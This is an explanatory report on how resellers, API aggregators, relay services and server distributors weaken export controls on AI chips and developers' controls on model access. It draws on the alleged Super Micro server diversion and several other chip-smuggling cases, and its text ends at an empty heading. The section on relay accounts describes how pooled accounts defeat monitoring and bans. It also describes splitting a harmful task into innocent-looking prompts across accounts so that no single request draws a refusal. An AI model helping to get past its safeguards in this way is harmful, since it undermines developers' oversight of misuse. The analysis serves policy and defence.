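# Intermediaries and resellers as weak points in AI safety controls

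## How AI chips and models reach their users, and what each seller can see

Artificial intelligence depends on specialised chips, which do the arithmetic, and on models, the trained systems that run on those chips. Many users get neither directly from the maker. An intermediary is any party between the maker of a chip or model and its end user, the person or organisation that uses it, even if someone else's name is on the order or account. Distributors, server makers, cloud platforms and resellers are all intermediaries. Governments and companies apply most of their controls at the maker's end. A government decides which countries may buy a chip. A developer, the company that trains a model and sets the terms on which others may use it, decides who may open an account. How far these decisions affect the end user depends on what the intermediaries can see and whether they act on it.

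### The two chains

The chip supply chain usually starts with Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips AI companies use to train and run large models. A server maker buys the chips and builds them into servers. A distributor may buy the servers to resell, and a data centre operator installs them. The operator may use the servers itself or rent them to other firms, some of which rent them out again.

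Every seller in this chain knows its own buyer from an order, a contract and a delivery address, but mostly has to take that buyer's word for what happens afterwards. Diversion means sending controlled goods to a different user or country from the one declared, and it involves a lie at one of those handovers. Remote access means using chips in another country over a network. It requires no lie about the delivery, because the servers stay at the declared location.

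A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, runs its models on servers and opens them to other people's software through an API, the channel through which software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. A firm building an application, such as a coding assistant, can buy access from the developer, from a cloud platform such as Amazon's, or from an API aggregator, a business that offers many developers' models through one API and one bill. The longest ordinary chain therefore runs from developer to cloud platform to aggregator to application to end user. Each intermediary forwards requests and returns answers, so an inspector has no physical goods or serial numbers to check.

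### Controls on chips

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or users. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Its controls on advanced AI chips date from 7 October 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later. The exporter states in its licence application what it is shipping, to whom and for what use. Officials grant or refuse the licence, and may later visit the declared address to check whether the goods are there.

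Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the buyer's ownership as well as its location. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone further and put the whole world into licensing tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

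On 8 December 2025 President Trump loosened the controls by announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip from the generation before its newest, to China, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. Axios reported in *DOJ: 2 men detained over scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China* that prosecutors announced charges the same day against two men over an alleged plan to smuggle H200s and other chips into China.

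The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. Officials had until then started from a presumption of denial. For the H200 and chips of similar or lower power they would now judge each application on its merits, provided that the exporter met a set of conditions:

- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume that goes to customers for use in the United States.
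- An independent American laboratory tests the chips before export, by sample if it chooses, to confirm that they match the application.
- The final recipient runs "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, meaning that it identifies its own customers, verifies who they are, assesses the risk and keeps records, so as to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
- The exporter hands over a list of remote end users who are in, or whose ultimate parent is in, any of eight places, among them China, Russia and Iran.

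The laboratory condition also gives the government a way to collect its share. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), chips from foreign factories would presumably have to enter the United States for testing and be subject to a 25% tariff on entry.

The laboratory checks the hardware and the cap limits the quantity, but neither controls who ends up using the chips. For that, the rule relies on the recipient's KYC procedures and the list of remote users. For both, the exporter is certifying the conduct of a customer in another country, whose records it does not hold. BIS commits to checking the certifications routinely, using whatever methods it considers appropriate.

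The licensed trade in AI chips with China was small and short-lived. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deliveries to the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent began in August, under import licences that China grants case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

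Under the newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for chips they know will go into data centres, anywhere in the world, that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned customers. Morrison Foerster reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. The purpose, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments.

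### Controls on models

No comparable body of law governs who may use a model. The November 2026 rule removed the only export classification for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, do not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The main control is therefore the developer's terms of service, along with any checks the developer runs to enforce them.

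Anthropic has more of these checks than most companies. It does not offer Claude in China, and Zilan Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, a 2026 study of the resale market, rates its blocking as the most rigorous of any company's. A new user has to confirm a phone number, which must be from a supported location and cannot be internet-based, according to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*. Qian reports that the user also needs a foreign payment card and a matching billing address.

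Those checks cover where a customer appears to be, and in September 2025 Anthropic added a rule about who owns the customer. Chinese firms were reaching Claude through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries, so *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Anthropic said it was concerned that such owners can face legal pressure to share data or help intelligence services, and that they could use Claude for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The US chip rules had already begun to consider a buyer's parent company as well as its address in November 2023.

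In April 2026 Anthropic also began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that a prompt may appear when a user tries to use certain capabilities, or during routine integrity checks. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the documents. Organisations can also be verified, and must supply a legal name, an address, a registration number and the photo ID of the person applying. The requirements do not include naming the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, although the 2025 rule is based on ownership. Anthropic may use the registration number to find the owner.

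After sign-up, sellers monitor accounts and ban some of them. Anthropic (2026) counted 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million in the previous half-year. Users appealed about 398,000 of the bans, and roughly one appeal in ten succeeded. The totals cover every kind of violation and are hard to interpret, because they would rise with more abuse, with better detection, or if the same few operators opened new accounts as fast as the old ones closed.

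A government order in June 2026 showed how little even this developer knew about its users. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and switched both models off for everyone. Amazon also sold the models, and The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic had to ask Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for all users in all regions. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The photo checks were two months old when the order arrived, but they had evidently not given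 Anthropic a way to sort its accounts by nationality.

### One request, two routes

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts what a seller of model access can know about a customer into four kinds of signal. CNAS devised them to catch distillation, but they can help detect any kind of misuse.

- **Prompt signals** are the content: what the request is for, and what the model returns.
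- **Identity signals** show who is asking: the account's email, payment card, billing address and age, and the API key, a secret string that identifies the account to be billed.
- **Network signals** show where the request comes from, such as its internet address and whether that fits the registered location.
- **Behavioural signals** appear only over time, in the volume of requests, in templates that recur across many accounts, or in a sudden switch to a new model on its release.

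When a programmer's software sends a question to Claude directly through Anthropic, the request arrives with the programmer's own API key attached. Anthropic can read the question, look up the account behind the key, check the internet address against the billing address, and compare the request with everything else the account has sent. CNAS describes this as near-total visibility.

If the programmer goes through an aggregator, the software sends the same question with a key that the aggregator issued. The aggregator records whom to bill, then forwards the question under its own key and from its own servers.

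| Signal | What the developer sees on the direct route | What the developer sees through an aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question and the answer | The question and the answer |
| Identity | The programmer's account | The aggregator's account |
| Network | The programmer's internet address | The aggregator's servers |
| Behaviour | One customer's history | Many customers' requests mixed together |

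The aggregator still holds the record that links the question to the programmer, but CNAS finds that the aggregator has no obligation to share it. The aggregator may also send a customer's requests to several developers and clouds, so none of them sees the full volume.

When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud platform, the request goes to Amazon, which then holds all four signals. Anthropic may see few or none of them, and may not even see the prompt, because Amazon promises customers that it will not share their inputs and outputs with the companies whose models it hosts.

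The direct route also has a gap, because the account holder may be a firm whose application serves thousands of people, all of whom reach the developer through one API key.

### Authorised, negligent and colluding intermediaries

An authorised intermediary sells under an agreement with the maker, and that agreement can impose duties. Cloud platforms are the clearest example. They can see a great deal, but CNAS notes that their business does not depend on any one model staying ahead of its rivals, and that their privacy promises limit how they can use this information.

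A negligent intermediary intends no harm but fails to check who the end user is, even though it has the identifying facts or could easily collect them. CNAS comes close to calling commercial aggregators negligent, because they earn by volume and have no formal relationship with developers to counter that incentive. Qian disagrees on the facts and describes legitimate aggregators as working under transparent enterprise agreements. Both may be right about different firms, so it is safer to call a particular seller's conduct negligent than a whole line of business. A server maker that accepts a declared end user without question is negligent in the same sense.

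A colluding intermediary knows that the real end user is not the declared one, or arranges the substitution. Transfer stations, for example, are unauthorised relays whose business is reselling model access through pooled accounts, which hides the end user from the developer. In the chip trade, the equivalent is a reseller who files false papers.

These differences are easier to see from inside the business than for the developer. Qian observes that a transfer station's set-up sounds functionally identical to a lawful aggregator's. A developer that sees one busy account sending many styles of request may not know which kind of business is behind it. If the developer mistakenly bans a lawful aggregator, it cuts off all of that aggregator's honest customers.

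### When the account is not the user

The common safeguards for models depend on an account standing for a user. According to Qian, monitoring works only if the developer controls the service the user reaches, identity checks work only if the developer can tie behaviour to an identifiable person, and a ban works only if closing the account shuts that person out. All three conditions fail when users go through a relay. The developer sees the relay's internet address, the verified face may belong to somebody who sold it, and a new account can replace a banned one within hours.

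Safeguards that judge each request by its content hold up better when requests pass through an intermediary than safeguards that depend on the account. A model that refuses a dangerous request does so whoever sends it, and CNAS acknowledges that even a transfer station cannot hide the prompt, because the model needs the prompt to answer.

However, developers do not rely on refusals alone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, which are methods of talking a model past its safeguards. It therefore pairs the safeguards on Fable 5 with monitoring, and keeps customer data for 30 days, so that it can find and shut down the attacks that get through. This monitoring depends on knowing which requests came from the same person.

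Qian's worst case is a terrorist who uses the same relays as an ordinary programmer in a blocked country. Qian infers this risk from how the relays work and documents no such attack, but the mechanism is plausible. Someone could split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and spread them across several pooled accounts. The developer would still have every prompt, but no single prompt would give it a reason to refuse.

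## The Super Micro case: servers sold through a pass-through company

Export controls on chips rely heavily on sellers to stop a sale if the buyer's story is not credible. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan allege that in one case, involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers, two senior people at the seller arranged the diversion themselves.

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a San Jose, California, company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and led its business development. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The court papers refer to the company only as a "U.S. Manufacturer", but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor.

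On 8 December 2026 prosecutors announced a superseding indictment, which replaces the first. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the new charges cover a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen. He allegedly used his own companies as a front to order servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, and for customers in China.

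### Charges, pleas and denials

No jury has heard the evidence yet. The four men stand in very different positions.

| Defendant | Role, according to prosecutors | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Directed orders from inside Super Micro | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Directed orders and managed audits from Taiwan | Fugitive; has not appeared in court |
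| Ting-Wei Sun | Brokered deals and staged replica servers | Pleaded guilty; sentencing in September 2027 |
| Shuwei Shao | Financed purchases and arranged shipment to China | Fugitive, believed to be in China |

Prosecutors brought the same three charges against each man. The most serious, conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the law that authorizes the chip controls, carries up to 20 years in prison. The other two, conspiracy to smuggle goods and conspiracy to defraud the United States, carry up to five years each.

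Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He admitted the three original charges and a fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors.

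Sun's guilty plea is the firmest fact in the case. It implies that at least one other person took part, since nobody can conspire alone, but it does not establish who. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, observes that such pleas tend to produce cooperating witnesses, though Liaw can still contest anything Sun might say about him. Patel also reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence.

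Super Micro is not a defendant. When prosecutors unsealed the first indictment, the company said it had cooperated with investigators, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote a week later that the men had deceived the company and broken its policies. The company cut ties with them, Liaw resigned from the board, and the independent directors opened an investigation into the alleged conduct and the export compliance programme. In May, Super Micro disclosed a second subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, according to Gerut (2026) in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*.

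In August the company added that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. That statement excludes Liaw, who was a senior leader for most of the period that the charges cover. Even so, prosecutors' account partly supports the company, because they allege that the defendants set out to deceive its compliance staff.

### The alleged route to China

The fullest official account of the route is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which accompanied the first indictment. Apart from what Sun has admitted, every step in it is an allegation:

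1. Liaw and Chang worked with outside brokers who had customers in China. The group used encrypted messages to discuss how many servers to order and where in China they should go.
2. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the court papers call "Company-1", to order the servers from Super Micro as if for its own use.
3. The defendants and the Company-1 executives prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the orders.
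4. Super Micro shipped the servers, many of which it had assembled in the United States, to its own facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1.
5. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them on to China.
6. The defendants put non-working replicas in the warehouses where Company-1 claimed to be storing the real machines.

Until the fifth step, the paper trail would have looked like ordinary trade, with a manufacturer moving goods to its own site in Taiwan and delivering them to a customer in the region. Unless that customer had a Chinese parent, the sales probably needed no licence, because BIS did not extend licensing to several Southeast Asian countries until November 2026. The shipments to China did need a licence, and prosecutors allege that neither the defendants nor Super Micro ever held one.

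The servers contained Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 chips. The January 2026 loosening of the rules would not have made these shipments lawful, because the B200 is too powerful to qualify and the H200 still needs a licence.

Prosecutors' figure of $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. They give a figure for shipments to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers allegedly went there. The true total is presumably much higher, because prosecutors also allege that "massive quantities" went to China over the whole period, and an FBI official spoke of billions of dollars' worth. But headlines about $2.5 billion of smuggled servers go slightly further than the published summary of the charges.

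About a fifth of two years' purchases came in roughly three weeks in spring 2025. A sudden jump like that is one of the clearest warning signs a seller can have. It may have looked less odd at the time because the AI Diffusion Rule, with its worldwide licensing, was pending until that May, which gave honest customers abroad a reason to order early too.

Reports differ on when the scheme began. Freifeld dates the start to around 2024, while China Economic Review, summarising a Reuters report on the plea, gives October 2023. The earlier date is the month BIS first tightened its chip controls.

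### Megaspeed and the Japanese buyer

The superseding indictment describes a second way of hiding the buyer that bears more directly on what Liaw knew. Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw kept working with Shao after the hold to obtain servers for Megaspeed and its customers in China.

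Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's compliance checks. Liaw then asked Sun to use a Japanese company to order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and said in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. On or about 1 April 2025, Liaw thanked Shao by text for "bringing big business". Prosecutors say Shao paid for the servers and coordinated their shipment to China (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

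If the messages are authentic and mean what prosecutors think they mean, they are the strongest evidence that the collusion reached the seller's top management. Liaw allegedly named the real buyer himself, weeks after his company had stopped dealing with it, which would suggest that he was not fooled by a buyer's false papers. He has not yet responded to the messages at trial.

Prosecutors allege that the customers behind Shao's orders included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. The Justice Department said Shao also owns a company that develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

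Megaspeed has said that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry. It is not a defendant, and it appears to be a different firm from Company-1, because Company-1 was still receiving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers two months after Super Micro put its hold on Megaspeed.

### How four controls allegedly failed

Super Micro's compliance staff were responsible for spotting buyers whose orders did not fit their business. By prosecutors' account, they did so with Company-1, holding back shipments and starting audits as its purchases grew. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the first indictment, describes how Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to have the holds removed. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could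 see, and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

The hold on Megaspeed failed differently. It applied only to that company's name, and the people trying to get around it allegedly found another company to place the order. To catch this, compliance staff would have needed to find out who was behind the Japanese buyer. Liaw allegedly knew and had a strong motive to hide it from them.

In end-user papers, a named company commits to a declared use, so a lie leaves evidence and exposes the liar to punishment. The papers give little protection when the buyer and seller agree on the lie. In this case, the defendants allegedly helped write the papers, and the seller's compliance staff then relied on them.

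The auditors also seem to have asked whether Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying. This was a good question, because a firm cannot use thousands of AI servers without a building that can power and cool them. Prosecutors allege that Chang helped to produce false leases in response. An auditor who contacted the landlords directly, or asked for electricity bills, would have had a better chance of finding the truth, because the conspirators would then have had to corrupt an outside source or forge its records as well.

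Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of replica servers to defeat the physical inspections that should catch a false declaration after a sale. Some stood in a rented warehouse for Super Micro's audit in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, known as a post-shipment verification, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

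These replicas could satisfy an inspector who counted boxes and compared serial numbers with a list, but they would have failed any test that required the machines to run. An inspector could have picked a few at random and had them switched on, or checked that they were connected to a network and drawing power. Servers still in boxes were also suspicious, since a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on scarce equipment would normally want to use it quickly.

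The scale helps explain the reliance on labels. In a separate US smuggling case, a buyer allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in 2023, or about $227,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers. Newer models cost more, so the real number may be lower, but there would still have been far too many for an inspector to examine one by one. A small random sample would have been enough if the inspector chose it without warning.

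The Justice Department describes the work before the December visit as an attempt to pass the inspection, but does not say whether the replicas fooled the government. In December 2026 the attorney general said that the investigation had been running for more than a year, so it was probably under way by the time of the visit. The replicas may have deceived Super Micro's auditors in August but failed to deceive officials who were already suspicious.

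Nvidia's vetting, at the top of the chain, mainly covers its direct customers and partners, and Super Micro is a well-known server maker that would have raised no alarm. Nvidia can also bar a named company from getting its products, and it put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it did so because Megaspeed refused to open some boxes, according to a Fortune report that Oreskovic links to. If those boxes were meant for inspection, Nvidia reacted to the kind of warning sign that the audits of Company-1 were looking for.

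Super Micro held back sales to Megaspeed about four months before Nvidia did. Nvidia might have acted sooner if sellers had been required to tell it about their compliance holds. In July 2025, the month after Nvidia's decision, Liaw allegedly texted Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" A list of forbidden names would not have stopped an order placed through one of Shao's companies or a buyer in Japan.

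Prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia of taking part. In early December 2026, days before the new charges, Huang told US lawmakers that Nvidia had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted its chips. He promised to "get to the bottom" of it. He also testified that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the level of its "customer's customer's customer".

The alleged Japanese order supports him on that point, and the end user was even further away than his phrase suggests. Nvidia sold to Super Micro, which sold to the Japanese company, which was ordering for Shao. Behind Shao were Megaspeed and then Megaspeed's customers in China. Nvidia could not have followed that chain from its own sales records. It could have required Super Micro to disclose the buyers further down, but a Super Micro board member was allegedly hiding them.

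Nvidia also argues that diverted systems are a bad purchase because it doesn't service or support them. A spokesperson told Gerut that unlawful diversion was "a recipe for failure" and that Nvidia's checks had led to prosecutions. Withholding support may make a smuggled server less useful, but only after it has been sold. The alleged $510 million of shipments in about three weeks suggests buyers in China were willing to accept the risk.

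### When the seller's own people collude

Requiring Super Micro to know its customers better would have done little in this case. Its compliance staff had already questioned Company-1 and stopped sales to Megaspeed. Stricter screening would have produced more holds, but the same two insiders could have tried to lift them or move the order to another name.

Super Micro could still have had better controls. If prosecutors are right, a head of business development and a regional manager, both of whom gained from higher sales, could influence the release of held shipments and the choice of auditor. A company can take those decisions away from its sales staff, but it is harder to protect them from a co-founder with a seat on the board, whom compliance officers may be reluctant to defy. This is presumably one reason the independent directors are investigating the whole compliance programme as well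 as the three men.

A duty to report outside the company would have made more difference. If Super Micro had been required to tell BIS whenever it held or released a large order, Liaw and Chang could not have quietly undone the decision. Officials with no stake in the sale would have learned of the first hold on Company-1. Compliance staff would still have had to send the reports, and colluding executives might have pressed them not to. But staff would have had a strong reason to refuse, because staying silent would have broken the law.

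Officials would also have needed the capacity to act on the reports. The Commerce check that Sun allegedly prepared for took place in December 2025, about seven months after the largest known burst of shipments. The Trump administration has since asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, which would double the export-control workforce, according to Gerut. Without more inspectors, many reports of suspicious orders would wait in a queue.

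Requiring Company-1 to check its own customers would have achieved nothing, because its executives allegedly knew where the servers were going and used the company to hide it. The same would be true of Shao's companies, if the charges against him are correct. Governments can punish such intermediaries but cannot expect them to report themselves.

The logistics firm may have been a better place for a control. By prosecutors' account, it moved servers from a manufacturer's boxes into unmarked ones and shipped them to China, so it was best placed to notice the one step that plainly broke the declared plan. Prosecutors have not charged it, and their published account does not establish whether it knew that the servers needed a licence. A rule requiring freight companies to check the export status of advanced servers before repacking them would have given an honest firm a reason to stop and exposed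 a dishonest one to charges.

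## Smaller resellers and false end users: other chip cases and the scale of diversion

Most of the other people prosecutors accuse of sending AI chips to China had no insider at a big manufacturer. They ran small companies, bought or tried to buy hardware through ordinary commercial channels, and allegedly lied about where it was going.

The table compares five cases, four American and one Taiwanese. A Houston company and its owner have pleaded guilty, and so has one man in the Tampa case. Everything else in the table is an allegation. The A100, H100, H200 and B300 are Nvidia chips, listed from oldest to newest.

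| Exporter or accused | Declared buyer or destination | Transit country | Goods | Value | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Hidden by false contracts and paperwork | Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100 chips exported; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200 chips stopped | $3.89 million in payments from China | Four people charged in November 2025; one has pleaded guilty |
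| Hao Global, Houston | False recipients on shipping papers | Shipped to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | H100 and H200 chips | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025; two other men charged |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles area | Malaysia or Singapore | Malaysia | Servers with controlled Nvidia chips | More than $300 million | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
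| Nine people in Taiwan | – | – | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China | – | Indicted in August 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Two Thai companies | Thailand (planned) | 750 servers, then 500 more | About $170 million for the first order | Charged in March 2026; neither sale went through |

### Buying at home, shipping abroad

Despite its name, Janford Realtor never took part in a property deal, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that its two owners used it as a front to buy chips and send them to China. Their supplier, Brian Raymond, ran a hardware distributor in Alabama. His firm acquired the equipment legally and then sold it to Janford, Tom's Hardware reported in *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to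 China*.

A distributor should ask questions when an estate agent orders supercomputers. Prosecutors charged Raymond as a conspirator, so by their account he already knew the property office was fake. A Tampa man who had used the office pleaded guilty to export violations on 8 December 2026, according to *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026).

The Houston case is the best established of the five, because Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted their part. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes exports and attempted exports between October 2024 and May 2025, funded by more than $50 million in transfers from China. The wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, also led to charges against Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Gong's workers at U.S. warehouses allegedly replaced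 Nvidia's labels with the name of a nonexistent company. Yuan allegedly helped invent a story to persuade officials to release detained goods.

In the newest US case, agents arrested Greg Lui on 1 October 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that Lui allegedly sold servers to the Chinese government. Lui's company was Earthmade Computer, and the servers went from Los Angeles through Kuala Lumpur, according to Faisal's *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) explains that exports to Malaysia and Singapore, the declared destinations, did not require licences at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the goods left.

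Faisal points out that the American buyers got their chips legally from suppliers in the United States. Export controls do little to restrict that first sale, because a distributor that sells to a company in Houston is not exporting anything and needs no licence. The controls apply when the goods leave the country, and by then whoever fills in the papers may have a reason to lie. Gong's alleged co-conspirators told sellers that the chips were for American customers, or for customers in countries that needed no licence.

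Diversion can also start outside the United States. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, a Taiwanese port city, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 over the 130 servers in the table. At the usual eight chips per server, the 74 that allegedly reached China would have carried about 590 chips.

### The Thai order that two companies doubted

The sellers' checks worked in the case against Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. Zheng ran a Hong Kong company that supposedly sold fitness electronics. Kelly had a consulting business in New York, and English was chief executive of an IT reseller in Georgia. The Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle* alleges that from May 2023 the three planned to buy servers in California and send them to China through Thailand.

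In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, supposedly for a Thai company, and 600 of the servers contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. The seller was probably Super Micro, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, which matched the model number on a purchase order to Super Micro's website. Prosecutors have not accused Super Micro of anything in this case.

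English paid more than $20 million in January 2024, and the order came up for a compliance review. He then asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was copied in. In early February the chip maker, evidently Nvidia, tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. CRN reports that the chip maker's staff voiced suspicions about the sale, and that the seller put the order on hold and refunded the payment.

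CRN reports an order for 232 servers worth $61,788,560, much less than the Justice Department's figure. The two may describe the same deal at different stages, because the purchase order that CRN saw dates from late December. At that order's price of about $266,000 a server, the 600 controlled servers would have cost about $160 million, leaving $10 million of the Justice Department's total for the other 150. That is a believable price for ordinary machines, so the 232 may have been a first instalment.

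In April 2024, English tried again with the same seller, naming a second Thai company and asking for 500 servers, but that sale also failed.

Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its "due diligence process works well". That is fair for this order, but if prosecutors are right, the buyers made detection much easier by copying a Chinese company into a discussion of a Thai order. In early 2024 an anonymous tipster also emailed BIS that English's company was trying to send controlled goods to China, and included screenshots of the correspondence. A more careful group, with a Thai accomplice to answer emails and a rented office for visitors, might have passed Nvidia's checks.

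The three men have not been convicted. According to the court papers, English wrote in one message that he wanted a written assurance that nothing illegal was going on, which may help his case. But when Kelly told him that the seller wanted more details about his company, its customers and its revenue, he answered, "I fake these weeks ago," which may hurt it.

### What an end-user certificate can do

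Before shipping controlled goods, a seller collects an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods and where, which often includes a promise not to pass them on. English signed two. The one for the October 2023 order stated that the servers were not destined for China or any other restricted country, and the one for the April 2024 order named the Thai company as the end user.

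A certificate verifies nothing by itself. Like the end-user papers in the Super Micro case, it is mainly useful afterwards, as evidence that a false statement was deliberate. It also lets a seller show that it asked, which protects honest sellers as well as those that would rather not know the truth. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for CNAS, argues that once companies have done enough to avoid liability, the law encourages them to learn as little as possible about who ends up with their chips.

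The Thai order failed because staff compared the certificate with facts that the buyers had not prepared. The people on the email thread did not match the company on the form, and staff could not independently verify that company. Both checks took little effort. The size of the order probably helped as well. Grunewald and Fist note that large purchases often involve a three-way negotiation between the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia, which gives Nvidia a chance to examine the order. Somebody who buys a few hundred chips from a distributor is less likely to face Nvidia's scrutiny.

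The search for chips continued after the refusal. In March 2024, weeks after the hold, Kelly allegedly drafted a message looking for partners who could act as a "pass through" for customers in China. Zheng told him to remove every mention of China. Any new seller would have had no way of knowing about the failed check. A duty to report held orders would have let officials warn other sellers, and it would also have helped in the Super Micro case. BIS did know about English from the anonymous tip, but the criminal charges came two years later.

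### Estimating how many chips get through

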